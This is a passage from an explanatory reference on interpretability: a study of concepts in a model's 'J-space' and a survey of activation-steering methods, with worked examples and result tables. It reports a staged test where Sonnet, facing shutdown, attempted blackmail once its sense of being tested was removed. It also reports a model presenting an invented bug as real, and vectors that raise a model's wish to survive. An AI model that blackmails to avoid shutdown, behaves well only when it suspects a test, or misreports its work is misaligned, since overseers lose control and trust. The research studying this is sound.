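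For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this concept, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" (invented numbers) would end up with 1 and 5, with everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, a swap made the new concept's answer the most likely one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

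The lens can also follow longer calculations. While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successively later layers. In a rhyming couplet, replacing "fight" with "light" changed Sonnet's ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". This agrees with what Maar and colleagues found using a different method.

### Reporting and reusing the contents

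Anthropic's interest in these patterns comes from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its work in specialized systems that run without awareness, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that many of these systems can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts circuits that adjust posture with a deliberate plan about where to go shopping. If the J-space works like such a workspace, tests should show that the model can report its contents, bring them up on request and use them for different tasks.

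When Sonnet had to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the answer. When "Soccer" was swapped with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In another test, it had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", while the model wrote only the sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one pattern serves many purposes by applying the same swap to several questions about one thing. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words, so the evidence for reuse is much stronger for some concepts than for others.

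Altering these patterns can also change how a model behaves. In one staged scenario, Sonnet learned from emails that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. Without any alteration, Sonnet wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of 180 runs and never attempted blackmail. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, it wrote this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs. It did not attempt blackmail in the other 167, so suspicion of a test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

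### What lies outside the J-space

The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in Sonnet's activations beyond what an equal number of random directions would explain. The lens finds about 25 active token directions at a time in the middle layers. Its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they show the token the model is about to write.

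Twenty-five directions can represent fewer than twenty-five separate ideas, because some belong to related words. After Sonnet had read only the word "shark", for example, the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any comma across the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer.

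Much of the model's competence doesn't depend on these unwritten concepts. When "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in Sonnet's activations, it said a Spanish passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Line breaks show the same division. The earlier study of Haiku found that a model can track the length of a line along a curve in its activations. When Sonnet was only continuing wrapped text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When Sonnet was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model tracked the length in both cases, but represented it as a number word only when the task called for one.

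Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest token directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. Doing this across the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions like the one about spiders almost to zero, but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. This suggests that the model can write down an intermediate result instead of holding it in the J-space.

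### Does the vocabulary shape the concepts?

The unwritten concepts are vectors whose strength can vary continuously, yet each direction in the J-space belongs to a token. One explanation is that the vocabulary has shaped how the model stores them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model whose only action is to produce tokens benefits from keeping intermediate results in a form close to its output. Later layers can then use them with little conversion. The other explanation is that the lens has directions only for tokens, so whatever it finds will look like a word.

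The best evidence against the second explanation comes from concept vectors built without the lens. The researchers made each vector by averaging activations over prompts about the same concept. They then split it into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately.

| Test | Variation in the J-space part | Success, swapping the J-space part | Success, swapping the remainder | Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed |
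|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

(In the first test, success means that the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. In the second, the new answer had to be the most likely one.)

The first result is partly circular, since the lens selects directions by their effect on output words, and naming something means outputting a word. The second is more informative because the model never outputs the intermediate concept. Some of the advantage may still come from how the lens selects directions, as it favours those with strong effects later in the model's computation. But the J-space part, though only a small part of the vector, produced most of the effect, and the rest had little effect when the J-space part was held fixed. This would not have happened if the lens were only attaching words to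 something the model didn't use.

These tests cover concepts with one-token names, such as China. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can miss others. The concept of a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up only as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection". In an appendix, they extend the lens to phrases of several tokens. Number words worked badly, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other way. Gurnee and colleagues also examined features from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a set of directions from activations without starting from the vocabulary. In some middle layers, the next layer's neurons amplified the features closest to the J-space more strongly than they amplified the token directions. The researchers take this as a sign that the lens only approximates the directions the model uses.

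The lens also produces a plain list, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", which doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. A model could represent relations that no such list would reveal. Some of the lists make no sense to a human reader.

When Sonnet had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the English word "big" appeared in the lens alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping the directions for "big" and "bigger" for those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The model wasn't about to write "big", so the "big" direction seems to represent a concept for which the English token is a convenient label.

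Another experiment supports a link between what a model would say and what it computes without saying. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied ethical principles. They later tested it, without asking it to reflect, on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and then had to report its progress. Haiku's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Removing 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. So training a model to say something can change its behaviour even when it doesn't say it. The experiment doesn't show that a concept without its own token would be harder to learn or use.

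These concepts may also be more like discrete symbols than one would expect from continuous activations. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and put the mixture into ordinary sentences. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they switched sharply to one country or the other. That makes sense for countries, since there is nothing halfway between France and China to represent, but the result may not extend to quantities such as temperature.

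Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the modern form of global workspace theory, see a parallel with the brain. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues note that J-lens scores are concentrated on a few tokens, as they would expect from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. They call the discovery a landmark but think the token-based method may exaggerate how many separate concepts are active. In their view, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that they observe in the brain has not yet been fully demonstrated in language models, though the experiment with mixed countries, which Anthropic added after their first draft, offers some evidence for it.

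In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on an open model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work neither shows nor rules out subjective experience.

The evidence supports a limited version of the first explanation. When a model has to report something or use it in an unfamiliar way, it relies heavily on directions that also lead to words. But a model can also hold things its vocabulary doesn't name, as the line-break experiment shows. A more direct test would compare models that differ only in their tokenizers, such as the 14 that Altıntaş and colleagues trained, on concepts that are one token in some vocabularies and several in others. If the vocabulary shapes what a model can report or use in unfamiliar ways, swapping concepts and answering two-step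 questions should succeed more often when the concept has its own token. Gurnee and colleagues propose testing their account's prediction that language models that also generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace.

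## Steering by changing activations

Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside a model changed one answer. Steering uses the same kind of edit to control behaviour more generally. It adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. The rhyme experiments did this, using a vector to turn a couplet about a brick house towards rain.

### The procedure

To make a steering vector, a researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the property to be controlled, such as praise and complaint. The model reads them all, and the researcher records its activations at one layer, usually at the last token. The steering vector $v$ is the average difference over the $N$ pairs:

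$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

When the model later generates text, a program adds a multiple of this vector at the same layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value steers the other way.

The four food sentences from the start of this reference make two such pairs. "The food is good" has the activations (3, 1) and "The food is bad" has (1, 3), so their difference is (2, −2). The past-tense pair has the same difference, so the average is also (2, −2). Tense doesn't affect the difference because both sentences in a pair share it.

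If the sentences in each pair differ in more than sentiment, the computed difference includes those other properties too. Suppose every sentence of praise were in the past tense and every complaint in the present. The difference would be (5, 3) − (1, 3) = (4, 0), which is the sentiment vector (2, −2) plus the step from present to past, (2, 2). A model steered with it would become both more positive and more inclined to write about the past. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of contamination as a general risk when researchers compute a direction from a limited set of pairs.

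### From the vector to the next word

Suppose the text is "The food is bad. It makes me feel" and the activations $h$ are still (1, 3). Each token $t$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $u_t$ in the model's final matrix, and its score is the dot product $u_t \cdot h$. Suppose the only two options are " happy", with output vector (0.5, 0), and " sick", with output vector (0, 0.5).

| α | Activations | Score of " happy" | Score of " sick" | Log-odds of " happy" | Probability of " happy" |
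|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 3) | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | (5, −1) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 0.95 |

The log-odds of two tokens are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels in the ratio, so the log-odds are just the difference between the scores:

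$$\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = (u_a - u_b)\cdot h$$

Replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ changes them by

$$\alpha\,(u_a - u_b)\cdot v$$

In the example, $(0.5, -0.5)\cdot(2, -2) = 2$, so each unit of $\alpha$ adds 2 to the log-odds. The result holds however many other tokens there are.

This formula covers only the direct path, on which the residual stream carries the added vector unchanged to the output, and it ignores the rescaling before the final matrix. In a real model, the later layers also take the altered activations as input, and the resulting changes in what they compute can matter more than the direct effect. The formula also doesn't show when $\alpha$ is too large. At $\alpha = 2$, the activations are (5, −1), further along the sentiment direction than any of the four sentences, and the later layers may never have learned to handle such a vector.

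### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Earlier researchers had run a new optimization to find each steering vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that subtracting one prompt's activations from another's could produce a working vector. The method, Activation Addition, runs the model once on each prompt in a single pair, such as "Love" and "Hate". It multiplies the difference in activations by a coefficient and adds the result to the activations at the first positions of a new prompt. For topics without an opposite, the researchers subtracted the activations for a blank. At the best layer, a vector for "weddings" made GPT-2 XL mention weddings in more than 90% of its continuations, compared with about 2% normally.

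The method worked less well for reducing toxic language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of text from a version of Llama 3 fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. For the older model OPT, it fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but the text became noticeably less fluent.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, made such vectors part of a broader research programme. They proposed studying neural networks by starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, whereas most earlier work on networks' internals had started from single neurons and the connections between them. Researchers would find the pattern for a concept such as honesty, then use it to monitor or change the model. To find a pattern, Zou and colleagues asked a model about the amount of a concept in many texts and fitted a linear model to the activations. They report that using such a pattern to increase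 honesty raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

A vector from one pair of prompts also contains any other differences between those prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, one with an answer that showed the behaviour and the other with an answer that showed its opposite. The prompts differed only in the final letter, A or B, and the researchers recorded the activations at that letter.

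In this design, the activations always differ according to the letter itself, which could be mistaken for a difference in behaviour. The researchers checked whether the activations also separated by behaviour, and found that they did from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the separation was absent at layer 9 and clear at layer 10.

The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B gave to the answer matching each behaviour, across 50 new questions, with the vector applied at layer 13.

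| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Wanting to survive | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Refusing requests | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Flattering the user (sycophancy) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the score it was meant to raise. But when the models wrote free text and GPT-4 rated how strongly it showed each behaviour, adding a vector strengthened the behaviour and subtracting it weakened it. The vectors hardly changed performance on a general knowledge test. Larger multiples made the writing worse, so the researchers used small ones.

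*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) describes a variant that doesn't need texts with the opposite property. It takes the average activation over texts with the desired property and subtracts the average over a sample of ordinary training text. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) points out that Activation Addition, Contrastive Activation Addition and several related methods all apply the same formula during generation. They differ mainly in where the vector comes from and which token positions receive it. None of them varies the steering strength from token to token, whereas the strength of a written prompt's effect does vary.

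### Vectors for instructions

Sentiment and flattery affect a whole text, so an imprecise change to the activations may be enough to steer them. An instruction such as "answer in valid JSON" (a strict data format) is harder, because one wrong character can make the output invalid. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, tested whether adding vectors to a model's activations could make it follow instructions like this.

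Each of their pairs consisted of a request, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", and the same request with the instruction added. They averaged the differences at the last token and scaled the result to length one, which gives a direction $u$. Instead of choosing one strength for every input, they calculated it from the current activations:

$$c = \bar{z} - h\cdot u$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average value of $h \cdot u$ on prompts that contain the instruction, so adding $c\,u$ to the activations brings $h \cdot u$ to that average. In the food example, with good sentences as the target, this method would add the full (2, −2) to "The food is bad" and nothing to "The food is good", which is already at the target. The researchers added the vector at one layer and at every position, since models tend to drift away from instructions as they write.

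The test prompts came from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. For the main experiment, the researchers used the 163 prompts about format, which cover 12 formatting rules (such as writing only in lowercase) and 19 languages. They tested Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They used separate prompts to choose the layer where steering worked best without making the text worse. If no layer helped with an instruction, they left the model unsteered.

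When the prompt didn't mention the instruction, the models followed it by accident about 10% of the time, for example by writing a sentence without commas. Steering raised this to about 30% in all four models. When the prompt included the instruction, the models followed it between 60% and 90% of the time without steering, and steering improved this in two of the four.

GPT-4o wrote five yes-or-no questions for each request about what a good answer would contain, then used them to grade the answers. Steering lowered the scores slightly, about as much as putting the instruction in the prompt did. In a few cases, the steered model repeated itself or produced nonsense.

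The instruction to end the answer with a particular sentence failed because that sentence is different in every prompt. The average may represent "end with a set phrase", but not which phrase. Instructions to avoid a word failed for a different reason. When the researchers multiplied those vectors by the model's output matrix, the forbidden word had one of the highest scores, so adding the vector made the word more likely. They solved this by computing a vector for including the word and subtracting it.

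The same check suggests how much steering depends on later layers. The vector for German favoured German words such as "die" and "im", which would help on the direct path. The vector for Hindi favoured "Indian" and "India", and the one for Urdu favoured "Pakistan", all in English. Raising the scores of English words can't produce a text in Urdu, so if the Urdu vector works, later layers must turn the idea of Pakistan or its language into Urdu words.

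A continuous control is better suited to length than to format. Stolfo and colleagues computed one vector for brevity and varied its weight. The table shows Phi-3's output when prompted for a film plot involving dreams, fist fights and a superpower.

| Weight | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

Over 50 prompts, larger weights also gave shorter answers. But the weight doesn't specify how many sentences to write, so the method doesn't guarantee an answer of exactly three. It worked better when combined with a written limit. When 200 prompts set limits of one to five sentences, a weight of 20 made the model respect each limit more often.

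Steering vectors can also work across related models. A vector from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 steered the base version, and for the smaller Gemma it worked better than a vector computed from the base model itself. This suggests that instruction tuning leaves many of the directions unchanged.

### Neurons, directions and learned features

A steering vector usually changes the inputs to many neurons at once. Turning up a single neuron would be simpler, but it would usually affect several features, because most neurons help represent more than one. This is probably due to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

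Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features. French text lies along (1, 0), prices along (0, 1) and recipes along (0.6, 0.8). A recipe with a strength of 5 gives the activations (3, 4). A value of 3 on the first neuron could mean French text with a strength of 3 or a recipe with a strength of 5. The second neuron is equally ambiguous. The two values together identify the recipe, unless the text is French with a strength of 3 and mentions a price with a strength of 4, which also gives (3, 4). If such texts are rare, the model gains more from having a third feature than it loses from the occasional confusion.

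Because the two directions overlap, steering along one has side effects on the other. Increasing the first neuron's activation by 5 adds 5 units of French, but the dot product of (5, 0) with the recipe direction is 3, so any later layer that reads the recipe direction will also detect 3 units of recipe.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to undo this sharing. It learns a long list of directions $d_i$, usually many more than the activations have dimensions, and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them:

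$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i\cdot h + b_i) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The vectors $e_i$ and $d_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $b$ are learned, with every $d_i$ kept at length one. In the basic version, the loss is

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first part rewards an accurate copy of the activations, and the second penalizes the total strength of the directions used. With only the French and price directions, the recipe at (3, 4) needs strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7. With its own direction, it needs a single strength of 5. If recipes are common in the data, training therefore favours giving them their own direction. The autoencoder can learn this direction without anyone specifying recipes in advance, but someone has to look at the texts that activate the new feature to work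 out what it represents. Rare combinations remain a problem. For example, this autoencoder would label the French text with a price as a recipe.

Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration of May 2024 is the best-known use of such a feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues had trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. One feature was active on text that mentioned the bridge, in several languages, and on pictures of it. The researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value. The model then brought the bridge into unrelated conversations and, when asked about its physical form, replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic made this version available to the public for a short time.

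The demonstration showed that a feature found without labels in a large commercial model can strongly and recognizably change what the model writes. It also showed that a strong intervention is imprecise, because a model that brings up a bridge in every conversation is of little use for anything else. A famous landmark is also an easy case, because it is concrete and has a name, and anyone can tell whether the steering worked.

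Steering with a sparse autoencoder also adds a direction to the activations, but the direction comes from a list learned in advance rather than from contrasting prompts. This avoids contamination from badly matched pairs, but training the autoencoder takes a lot of compute, and the list may lack a direction for the property someone wants to control. A mean difference takes minutes to compute for any property that two sets of prompts can express. If a suitable neuron exists, steering with it requires no new direction.

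### How far one neuron can go

A single neuron can sometimes control a behaviour. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Hongliang Liu (2026) describes a neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B that switches the language of the answer. When he increased its activation enough, the model answered "What is a computer?" in Chinese. The model switched languages on all 12 test prompts, and did so even when told to answer in English. Increasing the activation too far made the text collapse into repetition.

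Liu explains both limits with some geometry. Turning a neuron up adds a multiple $t$ of its output vector $w$ to the residual stream $h$. The model rescales the stream before each later computation reads it, so the length of the result is lost and only its direction matters. The neuron's vector is usually almost perpendicular to the stream, which makes the stream, the addition and their sum the sides of a right-angled triangle. If $g$ is the length of the addition divided by the length of the stream, the angle $\theta$ between the new stream and the neuron's vector satisfies

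$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad g = \frac{t\,\|w\|}{\|h\|}$$

The cosine is 0 when nothing is added and approaches 1 as the neuron's contribution outweighs everything else. For the language neuron, the two limits are 0.32 and 0.84.

| Length of the addition, relative to the stream | cos θ | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | English |
| 0.34 | 0.32 | The switch to Chinese |
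| 1.00 | 0.71 | Fluent Chinese |
| 1.55 | 0.84 | The start of the collapse |

Liu calls the range between the limits the control window. If steering a neuron makes the text collapse before the behaviour changes, the window is closed and no dose will work. A fixed dose can mislead because the same $t$ may be too little for one neuron and far too much for another, depending on the lengths of $w$ and $h$. The measure of success also matters, since a program that only counted Chinese characters would accept the repetitive text beyond the window.

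As a control, Liu turned up ten random neurons from the same layer by comparable amounts, and none changed the language. He also found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that turns addition into multiplication, so the model answers "3+4=" with 12. That change takes about eight tokens to appear, however far the neuron is turned up, while the language neuron can act on the first token. The language neuron is slower near the lower edge of its window, and took 96 tokens to switch the language at a cosine of 0.20.

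The direct-path formula would not have found this language neuron. A more complete estimate, which includes later layers but assumes very small changes, would also have missed it, ranking it in the bottom few percent. The neuron's effect appears only when its activation changes enough for later layers to amplify the change.

Liu admits that the control window is close to a definition, because "the behaviour changes before the text collapses" is what coherent control means. The account is informative only if it can predict the limits, which it does fairly well for the collapse. In seven of the eight models tested, output collapsed when the addition was on average about 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the stream, and for 15 new neurons the predicted cosine was off by 0.14 on average. The point where behaviour changes still has to be measured. Predictions of whether a window would be open were right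 for 11 of the 15 neurons, only one more than always guessing "open" would have got right.

Many behaviours may have no such neuron. Liu searched 1,200 neurons for one that would make Llama 3.1 8B answer in JSON and another 1,200 for one that would reverse a sorting task, but found neither. A wider search of 57,344 candidates for the JSON neuron found several that made the model open with a brace but none that reliably produced valid JSON. The architecture can also prevent this kind of control. Gemma 3 4B rescales the neurons' combined output before adding it to the stream, and the neurons Liu tested there could not push the cosine above 0.19. He expects the same geometry to apply to steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features, but has not tested this.

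### Where directions fail

Steering vectors rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept as a direction and its strength as the distance along that direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) distinguishes this from a second assumption, that concepts which don't logically interfere with each other have perpendicular directions. The first assumption explains why adding a vector should have an effect, and the second explains why it should have no side effects. In the food example, sentiment and tense satisfy both assumptions.

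Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on how angles are defined, and the usual dot product isn't always the right choice. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis from 2024 uses a special inner product to connect the directions that probes find with the directions that steer. Experiments on Llama 2 supported this version for a wide range of concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the others.

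Some features don't correspond to a single direction. Engels and colleagues found that some models place the days of the week around a circle. If a researcher looks for a "one day later" vector by averaging the steps from each day to the next, the seven steps cancel out and the average is zero. The standard procedure therefore gives no usable vector, even though the model represents the days. Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of the characters in a line lies on a twisting curve, so adding a fixed vector soon moves the activation off the curve. The next section compares methods that steer along such curves with methods that steer in a straight line. Csordás and colleagues report a different exception in small recurrent networks, which stored the items of a sequence by the size of a vector instead of its direction.

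Most behaviours that people want to steer are less tidy than the days of the week, and nobody knows their shape. Steering vectors often work on average but do nothing for some prompts and push others the wrong way. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs of a bad fit between vector and behaviour, using Contrastive Activation Addition on Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of questions about the model's behaviour and personality. The vectors were more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. In the food example, both pairs gave (2, −2), the ideal case. If one pair had given (2, −2) and the other (−2, −2), the average would have been (0, −2), which matches neither.

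These are correlations, but they give developers a quick test to run before they rely on a vector. Braun also computed vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, yet they steered about equally well. A successful steering vector is therefore weak evidence that the model has a single direction for the behaviour, or that the vector matches that direction.

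## Activation steering compared with prompting

A prompt also works by changing activations. When a developer adds "be cheerful" to a request, attention heads at later positions take in the vectors for those words and add something different to the residual stream. Heyman and Vandeputte measure this difference directly. They generate a response with the instruction in the prompt, run the model on the same response without the instruction, and subtract:

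$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation at token $i$ of the response. Adding every $\Delta_i$ back would reproduce the effect of the instruction, so any prompt has an equivalent set of activation changes. Some sets of activation changes have no equivalent prompt, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, while activations vary continuously.

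Steering can in principle do everything a prompt can do and more, but a steering vector is usually one direction, added at one layer with one strength. A prompt changes the activations at every layer, by a different amount at each token, and the model has learned in training to handle the results. Researchers don't yet know whether they can find steering changes that work as well as prompts.

### AxBench

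*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering on the same 500 concepts. Each concept is the written description of a sparse autoencoder feature. The model must answer an ordinary request and work the concept into its answer.

A language model then grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept ($C$), how well it addresses the request ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

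$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any of the three grades is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the question therefore scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. An answer with grades of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5.

Prompting averaged 0.894 out of 2, compared with 0.239 for steering with a mean difference and 0.165 for steering with sparse autoencoder features. Stronger steering didn't fix these low scores, because it lowered the grades for addressing the request.

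The test suits prompting because every concept comes with a written description that a developer can paste into a prompt, and the models had been trained to follow instructions. It should also have suited sparse autoencoders, since the concepts came from their features. But a feature's description usually summarizes the texts that activate it, and turning the feature up doesn't necessarily make a model write such texts.

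Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame the poor autoencoder scores largely on this choice of features. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, sparse autoencoders came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to its weights. That still leaves the autoencoders behind prompting, which scored 0.731 against LoRA's 0.641 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 1.075 against 0.602 on the 9-billion-parameter version.

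### Learning the changes a prompt makes

When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama 3.2 3B to flatter the user, the changes $\Delta_i$ were large at some tokens and almost zero at others.

Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), learns a separate strength for each token from the activation itself:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,z \qquad\text{with}\qquad \lambda(h_i) = \text{ReLU}(w\cdot h_i + b)$$

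Here $z$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. If $w\cdot h_i + b$ is 2 at one token and −1 at the next, the strengths are 2 and 0, so the second token's activation does not change.

To train PSR, Heyman and Vandeputte first prompt the model to show a trait and discard responses that don't show it or don't make sense. They then adjust $z$, $w$ and $b$ until the steered model, without the instruction, has nearly the same activations as the prompted one. The change can apply to one layer or to all of them.

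The table shows how strongly three models expressed undesirable traits (evil, flattery and making things up), on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers set the strength of each method so that its text was as coherent as the text produced with prompting.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, fixed strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
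| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, fixed strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

PSR matched or beat prompting on all three models. Most of the improvement came from training on the prompt's effects and from steering every layer, since fixed strengths did about as well as PSR's separate strengths when all layers were available. The separate strengths helped a lot when the method changed only one layer.

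For flattery in Llama 3.2 3B, all-layer PSR produced activations that were closer to the prompted ones, from layer 10 onward, than those produced by rewording the instruction. One-layer methods moved activations further from the prompted ones at the layer they changed, though later layers partly corrected this.

On AxBench, all-layer PSR scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 on the larger, both above prompting. The comparison somewhat favors PSR, because the training answers in AxBench come from a much stronger model and the prompted model never sees them. PSR's advantage also came from expressing the concept more strongly, and on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the request.

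Formatting instructions were harder. The next table shows the percentage of instructions followed in the format tests that Stolfo and colleagues used for their steering vectors. Here, PSR is trained to make the desired responses more likely, which worked better than training it to match activations.

| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
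| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompting and one-layer PSR | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

For several instructions, training barely reduced the gap between the steered and the prompted activations, which suggests that one direction per layer can't reproduce the prompt's effect. Five of the twelve kinds of instruction also need a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector can't specify. On the other seven, all-layer PSR beat prompting for three of the four models.

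Combining the two methods gave the best results, though it made the output somewhat less coherent, especially on Mistral. For a developer who can both write the prompt and change the activations, this matters more than which method works better alone.

PSR also depends on prompting. In the trait and format tests, it learned from responses that a prompt had produced. These tests show that activation changes can reproduce a prompt's effect and sometimes improve on it, but they give little evidence that steering can produce behaviour that no prompt can.

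### Steering only the first tokens

A prompt influences everything after it, so a steering vector might not need to act on every token. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, start from how a single attention head computes its output. An extra prompt token adds a value to the weighted average that the head outputs, and changing an existing token can have the same effect.

Suppose the last token of a request has a weight of 1 and a value of 2 in an attention head, and an extra prompt token would have a weight of 3 and a value of 6. (These are the weights before the head divides them by their total, and real values are vectors.) Together, the two tokens contribute a weight of 4 and a weighted sum of 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20. If steering instead gives the last token a weight of 4 and a value of 5, that token alone contributes a weight of 4 and a weighted sum of 4 × 5 = 20, so the head's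 output is the same.

Zhu and Zhu prove that a vector with this effect exists whenever some change to the token's activation alters its weight without altering its value. The proof covers one layer and holds the rest of the context fixed. The vector depends on which later position is attending, and the match can worsen as that position's activation changes. Longer prompts are harder to match, both in the theory and in measurements on OLMo 3 7B. The theorem therefore connects steering with prompting inside one layer, but it doesn't show that they are equivalent for a whole model.

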